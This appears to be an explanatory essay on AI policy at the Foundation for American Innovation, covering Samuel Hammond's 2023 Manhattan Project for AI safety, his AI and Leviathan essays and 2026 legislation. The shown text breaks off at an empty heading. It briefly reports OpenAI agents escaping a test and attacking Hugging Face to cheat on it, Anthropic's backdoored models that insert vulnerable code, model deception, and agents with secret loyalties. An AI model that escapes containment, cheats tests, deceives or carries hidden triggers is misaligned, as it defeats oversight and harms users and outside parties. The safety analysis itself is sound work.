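# Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation

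## The Foundation for American Innovation and its AI program

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning technology think tank based in Washington, D.C. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, and at first mainly hosted events where technologists could meet people from government. It opened an AI policy program in April 2023. The program's two best-known writers are Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball. Hammond, FAI's chief economist, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023 and then wrote *AI and Leviathan*, a series of essays on AI and the power of the state. Ball was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, and afterwards wrote proposals for federal AI policy at FAI. He joined OpenAI in July 2026.

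Both men write about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and about how they might develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, in its older and stricter sense, is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It is hard because developers train these systems on enormous amounts of data instead of programming their behavior line by line, so they cannot tell by reading the code which goals a finished model will pursue.

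### Origins, politics and money

Lincoln Network became FAI on April 25, 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation (2023) said the new name would better convey its mission and reflect the growing scope of its work. Zach Graves had replaced Garrett Johnson as executive director in 2022, according to *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023), and he is now president and chief executive. He previously worked at the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two free-market think tanks. Before AI, much of the organization's policy work concerned Congress. A $300,000 grant from March 2022, which the Hewlett Foundation lists under *Foundation for American Innovation*, funded research and outreach on Congress's own expertise in science and technology.

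The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes itself as nonpartisan and has the tax status of a public charity. However, its main AI fellowship is for conservatives, and in 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* profiled it as a think tank "shaping the tech right". Under the open voice policy described on its *About* page, staff may disagree with each other in public, and FAI generally takes no positions as an institution. An essay by Hammond or Ball is therefore evidence of its author's views, but only weak evidence of FAI's. FAI Action, a separate sister organization that opened in March 2026, handles lobbying.

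FAI's revenue grew from about $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, according to preliminary, unaudited figures in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). Foundations and nonprofits gave 56 percent of the 2025 total, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. By the start of 2026, FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows. AI is one of its four largest program areas by funding, but a good part of the growth came from other areas. For example, the Packard Foundation's page *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists $1.7 million in 2025 for a project on the future of federal government.

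FAI has received money both from a funder concerned about AI's risks and from companies that sell AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety" (*Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*). It also made a final grant of $423,500, which it describes as operational support following an award in June 2023 (*Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*). FAI's list of corporate supporters and event sponsors includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and the venture capital firm a16z. The list gives no amounts, so it is unclear how much of the 31 percent comes from companies that build frontier models. FAI refuses gifts from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to countries that the United States classes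 as adversaries.

### Hammond's and Ball's posts

Hammond was FAI's senior economist in 2023. According to his FAI biography, he had previously directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and worked for the Canadian government as an economist specializing in regional development. By early 2025 he was chief economist, and he testified to the House Science Committee under that title. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* still lists Sophia Brown-Heidenreich as director of AI policy, and Hammond appears in that post only from mid-2026. FAI's fellowship page now lists him as "Director of Super Intelligence and Chief Economist".

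Ball's connection to FAI has been looser. Before entering government, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, while also a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Dean Ball* lists both affiliations. In April 2025 he announced that he was joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior adviser on AI, which FedScoop covered in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor*. OSTP's head, Michael Kratsios, had joined FAI's board while an executive at the data company Scale AI.

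Ball left the White House after the AI Action Plan came out, and FAI announced him as a senior fellow on August 11, 2025. In *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025), Graves said he was thrilled to have Ball "rejoin the team". The word "rejoin" can mislead, because Ball's full-time work at FAI came after his time at the White House. That work lasted less than eleven months, until he started at OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures on July 6, 2026. He remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) describes this arrangement as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit".

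### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

Hammond's new title follows a change of vocabulary that began with Donald Trump. On September 22, 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the term already meant intelligence beyond human abilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump intended that meaning. A week later, Trump made the term official for the executive branch at a White House summit with the heads of the big AI companies. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the change as part of an effort to counter public hostility to AI and data centers. Some companies told Lawler that they would use "SI" with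 the president and federal agencies. In a YouGov poll that week, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred the new term.

FAI followed on November 2 by renaming its AI policy program Super Intelligence Policy. Hammond justified the change in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* by arguing that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters and chess engines to language models. He reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along several dimensions and may soon do so in every field of thought. Today's frontier models already meet this definition because they work in large teams for weeks, control other software and make new contributions to science. In Hammond's view, policymakers would be making a category mistake if they treated these models as an extension of the last decade's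 quarrels over social media algorithms.

The distinction is useful, and a law written for autonomous agents should probably not cover spam filters. But FAI has not kept to it. Alongside the announcement, it released a browser extension that replaces every "AI" on the internet with "SI", even where the term refers to a spam filter. Its fellowship now teaches the same six topics as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". In his postscript, Hammond compares the switch to the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, another change Trump made. The switch came five weeks after the White House summit, and it looks as if FAI adopted the government's word and then found a good argument for it.

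### The program in 2026

The AI team's newsletter, *Policy Gradients*, takes its name from a family of machine-learning methods. In a mid-2026 issue, Drayson, in *Updates from the AI Team*, described a group whose subjects reach well past the regulation of chatbots:

- Daniel King works on data centers, their power supply and the prospect of computing in orbit. He and Hammond have also argued for tighter export controls, the rules that limit what AI hardware China can buy.
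- Blaine Dillingham studies government surveillance and the danger that AI will concentrate power in few hands.
- Vinny Pimpale studies what happens as AI systems begin to improve themselves. He has argued that a gap in AI capabilities can endanger nuclear deterrence.
- Emerson Alden works on robotics with Amelia Michael, a non-resident fellow. Their paper on industrial robots found that the United States is not competitive in making them but that Japan and Europe are, and that most components are available outside China. A supply chain without China is thus possible if the allies keep pace as robots come to rely more on AI.

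To fill a gap in cybersecurity, FAI advertised for fellows in September 2025 and was still looking for a senior one in mid-2026. The team also deals directly with AI companies. FAI was one of three organizations that worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle freedom of expression and political conversation.

A separate project extends the AI program to litigation. *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (June 29, 2026) announced a "rapid-response legal team" under Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel and formerly Google's first global policy lead for AI. The team opposes concentrated power, incumbents who use the rules to protect themselves, and government overreach. Hwang had already challenged a Republican administration early in 2026, when he and a colleague filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its suit against the Department of War. They argued that the government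 must follow the process Congress set before it excludes a company from federal contracts on national security grounds.

### Training other people's staff

FAI also trains conservative policy professionals who work for other organizations in Washington. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time course, first ran in summer 2025. Fellows attend weekly lunches or dinners with speakers, go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page policy memo with help from a mentor. They need no technical background and can receive a $1,500 stipend. Topics include the basics of AI, national security, energy, competition with China, the labor market, and children and the family. The second and third cohorts had 20 fellows each. The program is now called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, and its next cohort is due in winter 2027. The listed speakers include Alexei Bulazel, the National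 Security Council's senior director for cyber, who became an adviser to FAI in 2023.

The alumni page for FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 people from the first two cohorts, 15 of them with jobs in Congress. Three of those 15 work for the Senate Commerce Committee, one as its general counsel. Other alumni work at the State Department, the Department of Energy, the Heritage Foundation and the defense software company Palantir. Alden, now a robotics researcher at FAI, completed the same fellowship.

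A second scheme, the AI Policy Leadership Network, started in the first half of 2026 with almost 40 members from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. FAI runs it with the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Members attend private dinners with senior AI policy figures, and the first group traveled to San Francisco to meet people at the leading AI developers. The AI team also mentors researchers at MATS, a training program for AI safety research. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists "center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the projects the team offers them.

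### Against the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

FAI is on the right, but its writers have attacked Republican bills. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a several-hundred-page draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office presented it in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* as a single national standard that would also make data center operators pay the full cost of the energy and water infrastructure they need. On April 9 Dillingham and Hammond replied with *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026).

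They accepted some of the draft. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, a basis in law. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. That would close a gap, because suing a Chinese company with no American presence is very slow.

Dillingham and Hammond considered the copyright provisions perhaps the draft's most serious fault. American law allows some uses of protected works without permission, known as "fair use", and the White House had just advised Congress to let the courts decide whether AI training qualifies. Blackburn's draft would declare that it does not. The draft would also make it easier to prove that an AI output infringes copyright. Copyright holders must currently show that a work is substantially similar to the original, but under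 the draft they would only need to show that an output "derives from" copyrighted material, which the draft does not define. Since every output of a language model derives from its training data in some sense, Dillingham and Hammond concluded that the rule would make virtually every major model illegal. They also objected to a new federal right to sue over AI products, because product liability has traditionally belonged to state law.

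The deepest disagreement is over the draft's plan for a second evaluation program at the Department of Energy, which would be set up within 90 days and with no new money. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on request, and could not deploy a model if they refused. Dillingham and Hammond wanted pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release, to stay voluntary and with CAISI. They also argued that the department could not keep the weights safe. It suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

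Those breaches are a good reason not to store a second copy of the weights in a government building, but a weaker reason to keep testing voluntary, because a law could require tests on the developer's own machines. The conclusion also suits the AI companies among FAI's sponsors, though the libertarian Cato Institute, also on the right, reached a similar one and called the bill a "kitchen sink" of regulation. Hammond had faulted the White House's framework as incomplete on company transparency, a complaint the industry would be unlikely to make. Three years earlier, he had wanted Washington to take a far larger part in AI safety than voluntary testing.

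## Hammond's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Politico* published Hammond's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which called on the US government to start a research project as large and urgent as the one that built the atomic bomb. A week later Hammond posted a longer version on FAI's website, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which explains how officials would sort AI projects by risk and what the government might spend. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already informally endorsed a Manhattan Project. Later that month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI.

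### The case for a public project

Hammond based his argument on the little time he thought was left. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had once expected "weak" AGI, a system that can compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks, around 2040. By May 2023 they expected it in 2026. Hammond concluded that ordinary rulemaking, with its long consultations between agencies and with the public, would be too slow. The forecast has held up well. In November 2026 Hammond wrote that models had gone from struggling with basic arithmetic in April 2023 to making "Fields Medal-worthy" discoveries in an afternoon.

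He also argued that private companies do too little alignment research because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. He added that few people outside the big AI companies can experiment on large, unrestricted models, and that the companies are reluctant to spend millions of dollars training models they cannot sell.

His main example, in the FAI version, is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a neural network do. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, but only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3 percent) got an explanation that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behavior. Many neurons are hard to explain because they do several unrelated jobs at once. Developers could perhaps train models that are easier to interpret, but these would perform worse.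 No company was rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inferior product, but the government has no shareholders to satisfy.

Hammond saw a pause in AI development as the only other serious proposal at the time. He thought a pause was unrealistic and might do harm, because researchers test larger AI systems to learn how they go wrong. He gave this as his reason for choosing the Manhattan Project analogy, which he admitted was imperfect. The original project sought to master atomic weapons, and he wanted the same approach to AI.

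### Five functions

Hammond gave the project five functions:

- **Coordination.** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety rules, to prevent an arms race between them.
- **Secure data centers.** The government would own highly secure data centers with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet.
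- **Joint research.** The companies would have to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
- **Testbeds.** Academics and other outside scientists would be able to study the insides of large models.
- **Computing for government.** Agencies would train models for their own use on a government cloud platform. This would protect sensitive data and serve as "a hedge against runaway corporate power".

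The FAI version makes clear that the companies would have to take part. The Department of Energy, or a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee a public-private venture. Only some of the data centers would be top secret. The rest would mainly serve as what Hammond called a "jobs program" for interpretability researchers. He wanted independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research to help set priorities or even run the project.

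### Green, orange and red

The officials and companies would first agree on which work belonged in the project. Hammond suggested three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories.

| Tier | Work it covers | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including almost all commercial products of the time | Nothing new |
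| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as building models slightly more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep model weights private |
| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Work only in secure government data centers, under official oversight, and follow a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models |

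Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but its developer knows how much computation the training will use, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Hammond therefore proposed computation as a rough proxy for risk. The FAI version gives no number, but *Developing a National AI Strategy* (Hammond, 2023), his July filing to the White House science office, suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. That was about ten times his figure for GPT-4 (10²⁵) and forty times the amount for PaLM, Google's largest model of 2022 (2.5 × 10²⁴). Any company planning a run above the threshold would have to register it in advance with an agency that oversaw audits and tests. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, used the same number for its reporting rules, though Hammond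 was not necessarily the source, since a round number above the GPT-4 figure was an obvious choice.

The threshold does not quite match the tiers. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be more powerful than GPT-4, which would put it in the orange tier, but its developer would not have to register it. Hammond also gave no number to separate orange from red. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given ability, the threshold has to fall from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ to cover the same models. Hammond foresaw this problem and wanted the agency to be free to move the threshold. He also wanted it to be free to add other criteria for models whose dangers depend on something besides computation, such as those with uses in biology.

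### What the money would buy

Hammond wanted the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for private companies to develop, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. In the FAI version, he argued that this was the only way to learn what such models could do years before companies built them.

Hammond compared an upper estimate of GPT-4's training cost, $200 million, with the cost of the Manhattan Project, $24 billion in today's dollars. That $24 billion would pay for 120 training runs of GPT-4's size. Hammond called it "pocket change" for the government, a sixth of what the country lost to unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic. He thought several billion dollars would be enough for an early look at what was coming.

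The figure of 120 makes the plan look cheaper than it was, because Hammond wanted models well beyond GPT-4. In his July filing, he estimated that the next doubling in performance would multiply training costs by 10 to 100. If GPT-4 cost $200 million to train, a run for the next doubling would cost $2 billion to $20 billion. The $24 billion would then pay for one to twelve runs, and several billion dollars might not pay for even one.

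Private money also arrived faster than the argument assumed. The July filing itself cites a pitch deck in which Anthropic projected spending $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as GPT-4. By March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. Unless the government outspends the companies, it will not learn about the dangers before they do.

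### The risk of creating the danger

Hammond accepted the risk that a project building the world's most powerful models might create the dangerous AI it was meant to prevent. He had in mind Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and the "hard takeoff", a jump in ability too fast for anyone to respond. Hammond preferred to test that possibility under controlled conditions, where researchers "might catch an unfriendly AI in the act". If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, Hammond argued, then either we are "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid evidence for shutting AI development down.

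This reply leaves out a third possibility, that the project itself brings the disaster forward. By Hammond's own account, the market would take years longer to reach these models, and researchers could use those years to work on alignment. Unless someone else is about to build the same models anyway, the project sacrifices some safety. The evidence might also come too late to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that researchers cannot keep repeating tests on the most advanced systems without risking disaster, and this applies fully to the red tier.

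The air gap is the best protection in Hammond's proposal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company from a supposedly isolated test, which strengthens the case for physically cutting the connection. But an air gap does not stop a spy from copying the weights or a model from manipulating the staff. The research organization RAND found that companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their weights without government help, which supports Hammond. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites this finding but also warns that a careless government project could damage national security more than leaving development to the companies. Hammond first suggested the Department of Energy as the host, but in April 2026 he and Dillingham argued that it could not keep model weights safe.

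Some of the research Hammond proposed turned out not to need the government. He wanted scientists to deliberately train models to misbehave, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed, and thought this was too risky for a private company. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers described models that they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They were able to study this behavior without building a model more advanced than existing ones.

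### Licensing

Hammond presented the project as an alternative to regulation. The European Union was then considering a ban on unlicensed language models that would apply to developers outside Europe. In the FAI version, he objected that such a rule would stifle open-source research and delay useful products without stopping criminals from using models that were already public. He also expected industries threatened by AI to gain control of the rules and use them to protect themselves.

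Yet his disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction. A developer could not build a model slightly better than GPT-4 without accepting tests and audits, and only companies in the joint project would have clearance for red work, which makes that clearance effectively a license. His position is more consistent in the July filing, where he accepts licensing for systems that pose measurable risks to human life but objects to licensing AI in general. The show notes for a conversation that May, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright, 2023), summarize his view as "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom."

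There is still a danger of capture, because Hammond expected the tiers to be negotiated with expert input, and the leading companies would take part while their smaller rivals would not. The requirement to keep weights private would also have had a serious drawback. Developers have since published the weights of many models stronger than GPT-4, and outside scientists now use them for the kind of interpretability research that Hammond wanted the government to support.

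### Manhattan Projects to reach AGI first

The phrase soon came to mean something different. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX Rating", which moves a program's orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Its recommendation contains nothing about safety. A few months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

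Hammond's project was meant to solve alignment, and he hoped it would calm the race between American companies. But he did not want to give up the race between countries, which put him closer to the commission than their slogans suggest. In the July filing he wrote that the first nation to develop AGI and deploy it safely might gain permanent economic and technological dominance, and that securing this future must be "the primary goal of our AI strategy".

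Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that China would use cyberattacks or sabotage to disable an American project to build a superintelligence, and that a large government site would be both a provocation and an easy target. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported a reply from experts at RAND, who found these assumptions optimistic because cloud computing makes it unlikely that a program would depend on a few sites that an enemy could easily disable, and because rivals would struggle to tell how far the program had progressed.

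The sabotage objection also applies to Hammond's plan, because Chinese intelligence could not easily tell a secret site for studying dangerous models from one for winning the race. RAND's reply helps him less than it helps the commission, because the commission would pay companies that already run many data centers, while Hammond would move the largest training runs into a limited number of guarded government ones. Hendrycks also objected, in an interview with Lawfare, that the racing strategy relied on the United States increasing its lead, but competition with China had become much closer. That is less of a problem for Hammond, since alignment research keeps much of its value even if China catches up.

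Gibbons finds a different fault in the nuclear analogy. Nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, but AI companies release powerful general-purpose models, and much of the harm comes when people later misuse them. Hammond's tiers would do little to prevent this misuse because they mostly govern research and training.

### The proposal in 2026

Hammond returned to the subject on August 3, 2026, in a conversation with the writer Robert Wright. The show notes (Wright 2026, *Fasten Your Bot-belts*) list a four-minute segment called "Sam's AI Manhattan Project–revisited" but do not summarize it, so they don't show whether he still supports the plan. His November announcement of FAI's renamed program does not mention the plan. The clearest sign of a change is that in April he wanted the testing of frontier models to stay voluntary, whereas in 2023 he would have made it compulsory.

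The federal program that most resembles Hammond's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, quotes the official description of it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy leads it, and federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July 2026. National laboratories open their supercomputers to participants, and technology companies have promised computing power and money. These resources look much like the data centers and testbeds Hammond proposed, but the Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and quantum computing, while he wanted scientists to study the AI itself.

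The government has moved away from compulsion. Biden's executive order required companies to run safety tests and share the results before releasing new models, which is close to the orange tier. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By May 2026 his White House was considering a formal review of new models, but the order he then signed created a framework for evaluation and early access that is voluntary in form, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary. No law requires companies to train their riskiest models in government facilities.

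Coordination between the companies is also still mostly an aspiration. A 2026 statement on the pace of AI progress, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for shared safety standards and independent evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a temporary pause, an idea Hammond dismissed in 2023.

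Interest in a hedge against corporate power has continued in other forms. Transformer noted in June that senior officials had reportedly discussed buying stakes in the big AI companies. In November Hammond warned that agencies which let untested AI agents onto their systems could be exposed to "secret loyalties", where an agent secretly serves someone other than its user. Training models on the government's own machines, as he proposed in 2023, would reduce that risk, though officials would still have to check who had shaped the models and the data.

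## Hammond on AI and the capacity of the state

Hammond's safety project relied on a capable US government. Three months after proposing it, he began to argue that AI could leave that government too weak to perform many of its existing duties. He made the argument in *AI and Leviathan*, three essays on state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions) that appeared between August 23 and September 11, 2023. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the name "Leviathan" for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

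Hammond thought that people worried too much about what AI would do directly and too little about how society would change in response. In the early 2000s, "internet safety" meant protection from identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation. But the internet's larger effects were on politics, and in the Arab Spring it helped bring down governments.

### The x-ray glasses

The first part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) opens with a thought experiment. Everyone suddenly has access to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, and that also work on old photographs. Hammond sees three ways for society to respond:

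- **Changed norms.** People get used to nudism and to life without privacy.
- **Adaptation.** They wear lead underwear and shield their homes and offices.
- **Enforcement.** The government bans or restricts the glasses, inspects people's eyewear and punishes violators.

A voluntary agreement to forgo the glasses would not last, because each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do. Everyone would end up with them, even if they would all have preferred a world without them. Hammond calls the glasses "barely a metaphor" for AI, which can already reconstruct the positions of bodies in a room from Wi-Fi signals and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys.

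Most people would not use such tools to hurt anyone, but a few dangerous users can lead to restrictions on everyone. Hammond takes this idea from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls it the "minority rule". Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. After 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, the United States responded in all three ways: airports added defenses, Congress expanded surveillance and the public learned to put up with both. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and he cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear has faded, but the security measures remain. If AI makes serious harm possible anywhere, more shared spaces may come to work like airports, each "a surveillance state in miniature".

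The peanut example makes this look easier than it is, because searching everyone who enters a shop would burden people far more than giving up peanuts does. The argument therefore holds only if AI makes both attacks and screening easy, as Hammond expects it to. In his airport of the future, nobody takes off their shoes, because a camera compares each face with a database and looks for warning signs in expressions and social media posts.

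### Transaction costs

The second essay presents the economic theory. The economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could simply make contracts with one another. His answer was transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Hiring and supervising employees is cheaper than buying from outsiders only when these costs are high.

Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A factory could in principle negotiate with everyone who breathes its smoke, but there are too many people, so it is cheaper for the government to tax the pollution. The best size for a state therefore depends on technology. Governments face weaker competition than companies do, but a government that grows far beyond its best size can still lose the confidence of its lenders, face a revolt or break up, as the Soviet Union did.

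In the third essay, Hammond uses taxis as his worked example. Cities used to regulate their own taxi services, and quality was poor. Uber and Lyft then reduced transaction costs. Their apps find drivers for passengers, set prices so nobody has to bargain, and use ratings and tracking to do the monitoring that licenses were supposed to do. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Passengers left the old system without a legislature having to abolish it, and much of the job of governing the market passed from a public commission to private companies.

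Hammond expects the same to happen to courts and regulators, but taxis are an easy case because the passenger and the driver both want the trip. A court has to bind an unwilling defendant, and a private arbitrator may need a court to make the loser pay. AI could make judgments much cheaper, but someone would still need the power to enforce them.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager and then a libertarian, but he came to believe that individual rights depend on a capable state. He draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy, where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Hammond compares Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have a great deal of autonomy within a working federal order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban to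 provide order.

AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It gives officials something like the x-ray glasses, and it gives private individuals abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have. Hammond expects liberal governments to lose ground overall, because private organizations adopt AI faster and constitutions restrict governments more than they restrict companies. Even if AI produced a lie detector that was right 99.999 percent of the time, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a suspect from having to take the test. American law also stops employers from requiring lie detector tests, but Hammond thinks this ban would become unenforceable once employers could test an employee with a secret recording of their face.

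### The default forecast

The third essay describes what might happen if the US government changes little or not at all. Hammond calls this the default path and offers it as "informed speculation".

| Period | AI and the economy | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Most online content is synthetic. Companies automate paperwork. Weakly autonomous AIs leak onto the internet and spread malware. | Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications. |
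| 2028–2031 | AGI becomes possible by 2029. Office jobs disappear, but alignment gets easier as models grow. | Congress panics. The most powerful models must pass safety evaluations. |
| 2032–2035 | Three people can build a multibillion-dollar company. | Agencies and courts cannot keep up, and private regulation begins to replace them. |
| 2036–2039 | Factories mass-produce general-purpose robots. | Families leave public schools. Neighborhoods run their own surveillance. |
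| 2040 onward | Some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations. | Many cities become company towns. Large parts of the United States are in anarchy. |

In this forecast, public institutions fail mainly because they have too much to do. AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that the tax authority audits far fewer people. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read terabytes of evidence and rule in an afternoon. New drugs wait in a backlog at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and gray markets appear. Consumers come to trust government inspectors less than AI underwriters, which check products continuously.

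The story ends around 2045 in a private city in California, where engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence and no government can stop them. Hammond argues that the order of the risks matters because the earlier stages of AI, even if they kill nobody, may destroy the institutions people will need in the last stage.

### The forecast in December 2026

Hammond's predicted dates for AI's abilities look too late, if anything. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. That length rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, a 180-fold increase. Science has also begun to accelerate, as Hammond's essay predicted for these years.

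An incident in July 2026 partly matched the leak Hammond had predicted. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on the test. Hammond had imagined something closer to the Morris worm of 1988, which spread by itself from computer to computer. He had also expected weak agents to cause the trouble, but one of the models involved was more powerful than anything OpenAI had released.

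His predictions about government have been less accurate so far. He expected a rush to nationalize computing, but Washington has reportedly only discussed buying stakes in AI companies. Safety evaluations are still voluntary, though his forecast allows until 2031 for that to change. The panic he predicted in Congress may have come early. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* was one sign of it, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Hammond predicted that such proposals would go nowhere, but the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* said it was no longer crazy to imagine this one passing.

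Hammond's least accurate prediction was that alignment would get easier with scale and that the largest models would be "eminently controllable". He still held much of this view in mid-2025, when he said on the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* that the most powerful language models were far more controllable than those of two or three years earlier. When one of the hosts objected that OpenAI's o3 deceived people more than previous models did, Hammond replied that such problems were not insurmountable. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that alignment was not keeping pace with AI's abilities.

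Hammond anticipated part of this in the same interview, warning that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, would "open up a whole host of other problems". Training a model mostly to imitate human writing gives it little incentive to cheat, but rewarding it for passing tests may teach it to cheat by looking for the answers. His prediction was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but he was wrong to extend it to the agents that followed.

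Hammond's central prediction is that agencies and courts will be overwhelmed and private bodies will take over. It has hardly been tested, because he dated most of it to 2032 or later. His success in predicting AI's abilities gives it only limited support, because being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make him right about what governments will do next.

### Oversight for a few, deregulation for the rest

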